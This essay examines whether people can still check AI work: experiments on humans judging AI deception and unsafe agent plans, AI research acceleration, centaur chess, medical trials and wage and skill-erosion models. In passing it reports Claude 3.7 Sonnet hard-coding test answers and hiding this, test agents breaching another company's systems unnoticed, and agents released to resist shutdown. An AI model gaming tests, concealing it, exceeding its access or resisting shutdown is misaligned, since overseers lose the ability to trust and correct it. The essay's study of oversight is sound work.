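People could have contributed more. On 8.9% of the questions they were right and the AI was wrong, so someone who always knew whom to believe would have scored about 78%. But the AI's stated confidence did little to identify those questions, and on the deception questions it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Since the combined system relied mostly on confidence, it used the AI's answer at least 93% of the time.

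Help from the AI did not solve this either. On the questions where the AI was least confident, participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Nearly all of the reliable improvement came on questions the AI had got right. Another method split each question into smaller parts and gave people the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with some reading and research questions but not with detecting deception. For example, a conversation about gardening might be split into questions about gardening, with none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

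The participants' strengths were noticing social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the AI was better at recognising technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. On one collection of deception questions, the participants scored slightly higher than the AI. They were laypeople, and Xu and colleagues point out that experts might have produced very different results. An experienced accountant checking an AI's accounts should do better than a layperson hired for an hour. But GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model of its day, and a stronger one would probably leave people fewer mistakes to correct.

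*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest test so far on tasks related to the oversight of AI. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by agents, detecting lies by AI models and judging whether answers were biased. The 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, judged 62.5% of the items correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet judged 65.3% correctly.

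The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5%. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would raise accuracy to 78.0%, which is 12.7 points above Sonnet alone. The people's mistakes also overlapped less with each AI's mistakes than Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes did with each other. A person may therefore give a more useful second opinion than another AI, even a more accurate one.

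Shi and colleagues looked for tasks that AI models still found difficult, and rejected many that the models already did nearly perfectly. The 12.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a person could correct an AI in ordinary office work, where the rate is probably lower.

When Shi and colleagues gave people help from an AI, the people began to make the same mistakes as the AI. In one arrangement, participants saw Sonnet's top three answers in random order, with a short rationale for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they did better on the items Sonnet got right and worse on the items it got wrong. On the items Sonnet got wrong, they were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Participants often failed to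 choose a correct answer that was on the list. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list picked the right one.

Shi and colleagues also found no dependable way to decide whether to use the person's answer or the AI's. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best rule for each, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They still call complementarity a feasible and important target, because people get so many items right that the AI gets wrong. They suggest giving people evidence without the AI's verdict, as in the earlier fact-checking study, or asking for their opinion before they see the AI's.

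| Study | People alone | AI alone | Combined | Perfect choice between their answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% at best | – |
| Xu and colleagues, mixed tasks | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% at best | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, safety tasks | 62.5% | 65.3% | 0.3 points below the better of the two, on average | 78.0% |

Most workplace assistants are closer to the arrangements that made people worse at correcting the AI. The claims handler sees a complete draft and decides whether anything is wrong with it. To get the handler's independent judgement, the company would have to ask for a decision before showing the draft, at least for some claims, and would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save. An employer who wants speed and a safety official who wants independent checks would therefore design different systems, though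 both could accurately describe their system as augmentation.

These experiments also tested only judging, one of the four abilities. The participants had no running system to stop, and nobody was waiting for them to finish.

### Fewer unsupervised actions

Judging AI outputs well would protect people only against failures in the outputs they review. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, alongside others such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. People could lose control of AI in several ways, and augmentation does not affect all of these ways equally.

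Augmentation helps most against AI systems that do something harmful before anyone has looked. An agent with access to a company's accounts can make payments, delete records and send messages on its own. If an assistant drafts a harmful plan, nothing happens until a person carries it out. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI entered an outside company's systems, and OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Being able to stop a system helps little if people don't know what it is doing, and a person who must carry out each step at least has a chance to know.

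How much this protects people depends on how well they judge. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, groups without help correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, and groups that saw Sonnet's suggestions correctly judged 81.2%. If those rates held and an AI drew up one unsafe plan a day, the unaided group would let one through about every ten days, and the group with suggestions about every five. Having three people check every plan is already far more than most employers would pay for. A single user who approves almost everything, as users of coding agents tend to, would let through many more.

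A person who uses an AI's output also gives that output their own access. When a programmer pastes in code from an assistant, the code runs with the programmer's permissions, so a hidden fault can do as much damage as if an AI agent had put it there. A misaligned system that could only give advice could therefore still act on the world through people who trusted it, though it would have fewer chances than an agent and would need someone to accept its advice each time.

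AI that assists people does much less to prevent gradual loss of control. A minister who signs every rule an AI drafts may lose the skill to question the AI, even though it takes no action unsupervised.

### The same model as assistant or agent

An assistant and an agent differ mostly in the software around the model. In an assistant, the model produces text and a person reads it. To make an agent, a developer adds a program that carries out commands in the text, returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step, repeating this until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. A competent programmer can write a simple version in an afternoon. Therefore, whenever a model gets better at planning a project for a person, it also gets better at carrying out the project without one.

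If a government encouraged AI assistants, that would not limit what the underlying models can do. A hospital might use a model only to suggest doses, while another customer uses the same model to run a business overnight without supervision. The hospital's choice would slightly reduce the number of unsupervised AI actions in the world, but its subscription would help pay for the next model.

Some writers think even this understates the problem, because training itself makes models behave more like agents. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A page in its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that developers cannot make an AI a docile tool simply by wanting one. They train its behaviour rather than writing it line by line, using harder and harder tasks and keeping whatever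 succeeds, and long tasks reward initiative and persistence. The page's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. When asked to write code that would pass certain tests, it sometimes wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected, and users reported that it sometimes hid this. Nobody at Anthropic wanted the model to cheat, but the training had rewarded cheating that went undetected.

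If this is right, the model in an ordinary office assistant may have learned to pursue success in ways its user would object to, even if no one ever gives it access to a bank account. According to the page, companies are also building agents on purpose because users and investors want them.

Others reply that developers can choose what kind of system to train. Chin lists developing non-agentic AI among the measures against risks that originate with AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed systems that would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and would pursue no goals of their own. Such a system could advise a doctor or a scientist, and perhaps also check the plans of agents. On this view, the cheating happens because developers reward a model for passing tests that it can pass by cheating, and it does not show that every very capable system must become an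 agent. Chess programs, for example, have been stronger than any human player for decades without pursuing goals outside the game.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a useful adviser on a large project has to plan for a world full of obstacles, which a chess program never does. But the reply seems correct that the tendency comes from particular training methods and not from intelligence itself. So the disagreement is about whether anyone can train an excellent general adviser without also training it to complete long tasks on its own. Nobody has yet built a non-agentic system that competes with the best general models. Companies currently sell the same models as assistants and as agents, so people who use only assistants are relying on models that developers have also trained to act as agents.

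### Capable tools and misuse

Some people would use AI to do harm. Chin describes the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one in which a malicious person uses a capable model to carry out an attack more efficiently. The person intends the harm, and the model does not malfunction.

Misuse of this kind is also augmentation, since the AI might pose no danger without a person to supply the motive, the laboratory and the hands. Keeping a human in the loop is no safeguard when that human intends the harm. An assistant that let untrained people do expert work, which some economists would welcome in a clinic, would also let them do harmful work of this kind that requires expertise.

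Chin distinguishes misuse from loss of control. The two overlap when someone deliberately releases an agent and tells it to avoid being shut down, or when too many people have a copy of a model for anyone to stop it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse a customer or withdraw the model, but once people can download a model, nobody can recall every copy. Chin's proposed measures against deliberate misuse include checking who customers are, detecting and disrupting malicious uses, and protecting models from theft. These measures work mainly through the company that supplies the model and don't depend on whether a person or an agent does the work.

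The two reasons for favouring augmentation conflict here. Workers who rent an AI gain from having many rival suppliers, and gain even more if they can run a free model themselves. But having many suppliers and free models also makes it harder for anyone to stop a dangerous model. A single well-guarded supplier would be easier to control, but it could also raise its prices.

### Research inside the AI companies

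The claims handler and the nurse have no influence on how AI companies build their next models, and AI systems now do part of that work. If these systems improve AI faster than people can learn to understand and check it, people everywhere could lose control, including those whose own assistants have never made a mistake.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which Anthropic invited to examine how much AI was accelerating the company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing. The team also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about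 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the comparison period given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

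The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4 times. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

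Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to work out what it implies for individual researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that a model's abilities depend on computing power as well as on better methods. If better methods alone doubled the overall pace, researchers must be finding them two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

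speed of discovery ∝ √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of research takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about ten, but says the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about 12.

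Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. By this description the laboratory is a case of augmentation, perhaps the most successful one anywhere. People still choose the questions and read the results, and their work is in demand. A policy that rewarded companies for augmenting workers might well reward Anthropic, even though its researchers' success shortens the time everyone else has to prepare.

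The staff of an AI company have a better chance than anyone to understand, judge, veto and stop what its models do. But researchers who get ten days' work done in a day also have ten days' worth of AI-written code and analysis to check. Unless they spend far more time checking, they will examine each piece less closely. They could ask AI to help, but Shi and colleagues found that people who see an AI's answers become worse at noticing its mistakes.

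Outside the company, governments could stop the research but know little about it. METR understood a good deal after 11 weeks but had no power to veto anything, and it had access only because Anthropic allowed it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. During METR's work, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

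In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's reviewers had the job of looking for this and had access to internal data. None of the millions of people using Anthropic's models at work that summer could have known it from what they saw on their own screens.

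## How long people add to what AI can do alone

Anthropic's researchers, like many nurses and translators, still add a good deal to what AI can do alone. Their bargaining power and their ability to catch errors depend on this. A period of complementarity is the time during which a person and an AI together do some kind of work better than either could alone. Computer chess comes closest to a complete example, and a recent mathematical model helps explain why such periods end.

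### Good enough to help, good enough to replace

Suppose a surveyor has to estimate what a flooded house will cost to repair, and an AI system makes its own estimate from photographs and past claims. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, treat each of them as averaging a set of cues, small and unreliable hints about the true cost. More cues give a more precise estimate. (Precision here is one divided by the variance of the error, and it rises in proportion to the number of cues.)

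The surveyor and the AI may use some of the same cues, such as a crack in the same photograph. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the surveyor already has. If the AI uses 90 cues and the surveyor has 60 of them, λ is about 0.67.

People often treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence, a habit that psychologists and economists call correlation neglect. The surveyor worries about the crack, sees that the AI's estimate is high too, and takes this as confirmation, even though that estimate already reflects the crack. The surveyor therefore counts the crack twice instead of once, as a perfect reasoner would.

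Let τ_A be the AI's precision, τ_H the person's, and τ_0 the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case, such as the typical cost of repairing a flooded house. For a person who double-counts in this way, the AI's advice improves the result when

τ_A > (τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

and the AI does better alone than the two do together when

τ_A > [τ_H − 2λτ_0 + √((τ_H − 2λτ_0)² + 8λτ_H(τ_0 + τ_H))] / 4λ

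If the person already has less than half of the AI's cues, the first threshold is below zero, so even a weak AI helps.

Amin and colleagues plot a case in which the person's own cues and the prior knowledge are equally informative and λ is 0.67. If the surveyor has 100 cues, the AI starts to help when it has 68 and does better alone once it has 110. The table shows the average squared error, scaled so that 100 is the error of someone who ignores the house and quotes the typical cost.

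| AI's cues | Surveyor alone | AI alone | Surveyor who double-counts, with AI | Perfect reasoner, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50.0 | 71.4 | 51.0 | 48.7 |
| 90 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| 130 | 50.0 | 43.5 | 46.3 | 42.7 |

When the AI uses 40 cues, its help makes the surveyor's estimates slightly less accurate, even though the surveyor lacks 13 of those cues. When the AI uses 130 cues, its estimates are more accurate if the surveyor doesn't adjust them, even though the surveyor still has 13 cues that the AI lacks.

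A person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. With more overlap, the AI needs more cues to help the surveyor and fewer to replace them. At an overlap of 0.55, the AI is worth consulting when it has between 20 and 130 cues. At 0.75 and above, this range disappears, and the best arrangement switches directly from the surveyor alone to the AI alone once the AI has more cues than the surveyor.

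Amin and colleagues argue that overlap, the share of an AI's cues that the person already knows, depends on the line of work and changes little as AI improves. A better model draws more cues from the same records, but the person already knows a fairly steady share of them. On this view, if AI keeps improving and people keep using it badly, AI alone will eventually outperform people using AI in every field. The overlap can change if AI gets access to new kinds of information, such as readings from a moisture sensor under the floor.

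They also show that a perfect reasoner always gains from seeing the AI's estimate and always adds something to it, but the amount added shrinks as the AI gets more cues. When the AI has 90 cues, a perfectly rational surveyor reduces its error from 52.6 to 46.2. When it has 130, the reduction is from 43.5 to 42.7, a gain that few employers would pay a salary for. At 149 cues the AI would know everything the surveyor knows, so careful reasoning could not improve its estimate. Better training can therefore lengthen the period in which people add to what AI can do alone, but that period will last only if people have information that the AI cannot get.

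It also matters whether the AI shows its evidence. If a surveyor could see the AI's 90 cues rather than just its estimate, they would have about 130 different cues between them, and a perfect reasoner's error would fall from 46.2 to 43.5. This fits the fact-checking experiment in which people did best when they saw evidence without a verdict.

Two independent sources of evidence can be much stronger together than either is alone. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI who each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance that the patient is ill is only 6.5%. If both do, and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%, which might justify a dangerous treatment that one flag could not.

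The model is theoretical and covers only a single estimate. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real professions to later work. The model also doesn't include the cost of people. A firm that has to pay the surveyor would switch to the AI before the second threshold, while the surveyor was still improving the result a little.

### Chess

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Kasparov then proposed a form of the game in which both players could consult an engine, a program that calculates moves. In 1998 he drew the first such match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. At that time grandmasters chose the moves themselves and used engines mostly to avoid blunders.

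From 2005 to 2008, online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any mixture of people and programs. Two amateurs with three computers won the first, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Their American ratings were 1685 and 1398, the level of ordinary club players. Skill at running several engines and choosing among their suggestions had become more important than skill at chess.

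People often retell what happened next as a warning. Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that from around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people were left to prepare openings for their engines. One result from that year supports the date. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first in a field of 112 in the stage before the finals.

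One good result for a machine doesn't show that people had become a burden to teams that paired them with chess engines. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, judges that these teams, which players called "centaurs", came out ahead overall from 2005 to 2008, though Nickel directed the 2014 tournament and so had a stake in the format. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* checked the freestyle games, and games between engines from the same years, against a stronger program released in 2013. Freestyle entries filled 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the program's preferred move, but did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the size of their errors.

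The 2014 event gives a more direct comparison because pure engines and centaurs played in the same tournament. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines 53.5 to 42.5 over 96 games, with 24 wins, 13 losses and 59 draws. Twenty of those wins came with the white pieces, and Nickel (2014) concludes in *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from getting more out of the opening. The article also reports that a centaur team led by Anson Williams won the tournament. Gwern's date therefore looks at least seven years too early.

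The score somewhat overstates what the people added, because the centaurs had White in 54 of the 96 games and could run several engines, sometimes on several computers. A commenter on *Cyborg periods*, an essay on how AI might overtake people at different times in different fields, suspects that buying more hardware could replace whatever the human contributes. For anyone deciding whether to employ a person, the right test would be to compare a person working with AI against AI alone on the same budget, with the AI-only side spending all of it on computing.

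By 2017, centaurs (people playing with the help of engines) had more or less lost their advantage over engines playing alone. An engine called Zor won a tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. Ozymandias's tally of results after 20 rounds, in the computer-chess forum discussion *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, shows engines and centaurs mixed together near the top, with most games drawn.

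People kept adding to what engines could do for longer in correspondence chess, where the rules allow engines and give players far more time for each move. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes beating the reigning Russian champion in 2017 with a move prepared in advance, which engines had overlooked and which seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards then won the world championship, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. Meanwhile, neural-network engines had become much stronger. Edwards now thinks that people's main remaining hope of improving on engines is to manoeuvre slowly in blocked positions, over more moves than an engine can foresee.

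*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments are now draws. When nearly every game is a draw, we can't tell from the results whether the person is helping, doing nothing or doing slight harm. So the evidence that people now make engines worse is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. The record does show that the human contribution shrank to almost nothing in the two decades or so after a machine first beat the world champion.

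That gap is encouraging because it means an AI can be better than every living person at something while people still improve on what it does alone. But centaur players made that improvement by changing jobs, from choosing moves to managing programs and then to researching openings. Few people were needed for those jobs, and hardly anyone made a living from them.

In 2018 Gwern predicted that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before people became a liability (avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). One reader replied that nobody can generalise so easily from games with fixed rules, limited moves and no hidden information. Gwern answered that the people who had used centaur chess as a model for the future of work should not have generalised from it either.

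Both points seem right. In the terms of the surveyor example, overlap in chess is as high as it can be, since both partners see the whole board, whereas a nurse who can see that a patient is frightened has information the software may lack. People should therefore stop adding to what AI can do alone early in chess, yet they kept adding to it for about twenty years. But chess engines improved gradually over that time, and a hospital's software may not.

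### Trials with doctors and patients

Medicine offers better evidence about professional work, but many trials leave out a necessary comparison. To find complementarity, researchers have to test the person, the AI and the pair on the same cases. A trial that doesn't test the AI alone can show that AI helps doctors, but not that doctors still add anything to what the AI can do.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors working without AI, doctors using OpenAI's GPT-4, and GPT-4 working alone. The 92 doctors answered written cases about how to manage a patient. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 clearly helped the doctors, since those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others. But GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors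 who used it, so there was no sign that the doctors added to what it could do alone.

Members of the public did much worse with AI models than the models did alone in a study of medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home.

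The best-known success for AI assistance is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. In its 2025 results, radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers than radiologists working in the usual way, and did 44% less reading of scans. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement still depended on the radiologists. AI can also make radiologists' diagnoses worse, as it did in some circumstances in an earlier experiment cited by Amin and colleagues, because the radiologists combined its predictions badly with what they already knew.

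*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a Microsoft study, published in October 2026, in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked separately through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study did not test physicians using the system, so it doesn't show what they could have achieved together. A large lead for the AI makes it harder for the physician to add much, but in chess, teams of a person and an engine kept winning long after engines had a larger lead than that over any human player.

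Written and simulated cases also bias the comparison against doctors. Whoever writes the case has already noticed and described what matters, so the doctor and the AI start with the same cues. On a ward, a doctor might notice that a patient is limping or that a spouse keeps answering for them. Amin and colleagues would like someone to measure how much such observations add, but a trial of written cases removes almost all of that contribution. The bias may also run the other way, because the AI systems in the two 2025 comparisons are several generations old.

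### Wages before full automation

If AI stops needing people's help at different times for different tasks, the people who can still do the remaining tasks may prosper for a while. Korinek and Suh modelled this in 2024. Their model divides all work into small tasks of differing complexity. Machines can do the simple tasks and steadily become able to do more complex ones. Kulveit and colleagues based their simulation, in which wages rise and then collapse, on this work.

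A toy economy, much simpler than theirs, shows what causes the rise and the collapse. Every product needs equal amounts of 100 tasks. There are 10 people, who can do any task, and 90 machines, which can do only automated tasks, at the same speed as a person. Pay equals the output one more worker would add. At first no tasks are automated, so the machines are idle and the 10 people divide their time among all 100 tasks. Once machines can do half the tasks, the people do only the other 50, and both output and pay double.

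| Tasks automated | Output (start = 1) | Pay (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 80% | 5 | 5 |
| 89% | 9 | 9 |
| 91% | 10 | 1 |

When 89% of tasks are automated, the eleven tasks that people still do limit output, and some machines are idle. At 91%, every machine is busy and people have time to spare, so another worker is worth no more than another machine. Pay falls back to where it started, although output is ten times higher and nine tasks still need a person. With 190 machines instead of 90, pay would fall at 95%. Automation makes workers more plentiful and investment in machines keeps them scarce, so wages depend on which happens faster.

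In the scenario that leads to a collapse, Korinek and Suh assume that there is a most complex task a human brain can do. Automation eventually reaches it, and a faster version of the scenario changes only the date. In another scenario, complexity has no upper limit, so harder tasks always remain for people and labour can keep its share of income. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham finds this idea appealing because most occupations today are narrow specialties within what was once the work of a scribe or a philosopher. AI that made people more capable might keep adding specialties.

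Nottingham describes two objections that are hard to answer. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. The new job of prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants from an AI, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can do each of these can do the job as soon as someone invents it. Trammell also points out that high wages attract automation. In the toy economy, whoever automates one of the last eleven tasks saves nine times the starting wage on each worker they replace.

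In *We Won't Be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) asks what happens if AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. In this scenario, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People still have jobs and may be well paid by today's standards, but the economy would lose little if they stopped working, so a strike would achieve little.

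Labour can also stay scarce because of a rule or a preference. Korinek and Suh consider a society that reserves certain jobs, such as priest and judge, for people even when machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs". Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing after full automation became possible, but society would give up a growing part of what it could have produced. Nottingham objects that this forgoes growth so that people who already hold these jobs can collect higher pay.

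Workers' leverage depends more on why their work is scarce than on their wage. A hospital cannot easily replace a nurse whom no machine can match, even if it wants to. A law that reserves judging for people protects judges only until someone changes it, so their position depends on political power that the job alone cannot supply. Customers' taste for human service is somewhat safer than legal protection, because no single decision can abolish it, but it helps waiters and therapists only as long as their customers have money to spend.

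### Forecasts

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine expected people working with AI to remain the best available option for at least a few years. They relied partly on METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI could complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. If the trend at the time continued, models would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in almost seven years, and year-long tasks in almost nine. They expected AI to take even longer to handle vague tasks that depend on a lot of context, though they allowed that better algorithms would probably speed up progress.

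That extrapolation is out of date, because METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Even if models had followed the old trend until October 2026 and only then begun improving twice as fast, they would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2029 instead of early 2032.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. Every contributor to its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

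Later the same month, the AI researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Forecast | What it dates | When |
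|---|---|---|
| Drago and Laine, 2025 | People with AI stop being the best option | At least a few years away |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can replace the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because these dates are for different events. AI could replace the best AI researchers years before it can do a plumber's work, so one person could consistently expect the first in 2027 and full automation in 2040. People mainly disagree about how quickly automating AI research would lead to full automation. Those who expect automated research to solve the remaining problems within months put the dates close together, while those who think progress also needs factories, experiments and practical experience put them far apart.

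Of the three forecasts, only Erdil's might give the date at which people stop adding anything. Chess players could still improve on engines' play for well over a decade after an engine beat the best human player. In the surveyor example, the AI did better alone than with the surveyor's help as soon as it had a tenth more cues than the surveyor. A firm that also considers wages might drop the person even earlier. So even if a forecast correctly predicts when AI will outperform professionals, people could stop adding to what AI can do before that date or many years after it.

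*Cyborg periods* is probably right that each field will have its own period in which people add to what AI can do alone, and that the order of these periods may matter as much as their length. The essay distinguishes futures in which AI automates coordination between people before it automates AI research from futures in which it automates the research first. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will automate the research first. AI researchers, who are best placed to notice that a new model is dangerous, would then be among the first to have nothing to add to its work, while surveyors and nurses would still be hard to replace.

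## How relying on AI wears down the skill to supervise it

Amin and colleagues treat the surveyor's knowledge as fixed while the AI improves. But surveyors learn to judge damage by inspecting houses, and they usually start with easy ones. If a firm gives the easy houses to AI, its future surveyors may know less than its current ones. The AI would then overtake them sooner, and fewer people could tell when it was wrong.

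In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build this worry into a model of the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) They argue that AI will do more and more work cheaply while people's capacity to check that work grows slowly or shrinks.

### The cost of doing a task and the cost of checking it

Catalini and colleagues rank all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Having an AI do task i costs

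c_A = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI systems can draw on. Firms automate a task once this cost falls below the wage w. As K grows, they can eventually afford to automate everything.

The cost of checking the result depends on people:

c_H = w × t / S

Here t is how long a mistake takes to come to light, and S is the checker's experience. An accountant notices within minutes that a column doesn't add up, but a bad judgement about tax may go unnoticed until an audit years later. Whoever approved it is answerable for it the whole time, so Catalini and colleagues count the wait as part of the cost. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. (The formula leaves out the time it takes to read the work, which would be the main expense for a claims handler with 200 letters a day.)

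A firm checks a task only if checking costs less than B, the most it will spend. AI can safely do tasks that are cheap both to automate and to check. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check the "Runaway Risk Zone". Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably.

### Why the human in the loop may not last

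Catalini and colleagues call today's arrangement, in which AI does the work and a person approves it, "dynamically unstable" because it uses up the expertise it needs. In what they call the "Missing Junior Loop", junior staff lose the routine work that would have made them experts.

In the simplest version of the model, experience changes over time according to

change in S = T_m + T_sim − dS

where T_m is the share of their time that people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Experience eventually settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d.

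At a hypothetical accountancy firm, everyone loses a tenth of their experience each year and staff spend 60% of their time on routine work. Their experience, S, settles at 6. For simplicity, the wage and the checking budget are both 1, and a mistake in task i takes 10i years to appear. People can then afford to check a share S/10 of all tasks.

| | Tasks AI can do affordably | Experience | Tasks people can check affordably | Automated but unchecked |
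|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 6 | 60% | 0% |
| AI improves, staff keep doing routine work | 90% | 6 | 60% | 30% |
| AI improves, routine work falls to 20% of staff time | 90% | 2 | 20% | 70% |
| The same, with 30% of staff time on simulated practice | 90% | 5 | 50% | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate two separate effects. Better AI leaves 30% of tasks unchecked even when nobody has lost any skill. The loss of routine work slowly adds another 40 percentage points. Five years after the firm cut its junior work, experience would still be about 4.4, and the results might look good because the same senior people were checking them.

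Those senior people have their own problem, the "Codifier's Curse". When an expert supervises an AI by correcting its drafts and explaining its mistakes, the firm records the corrections and the next system learns from them, as with the translator whose corrections train a substitute. Experts might do better as a group if they all refused, but few know something that nobody else knows, so anyone who refuses loses the fee to a colleague who accepts. Experts may therefore be giving away the knowledge that makes them indispensable as supervisors.

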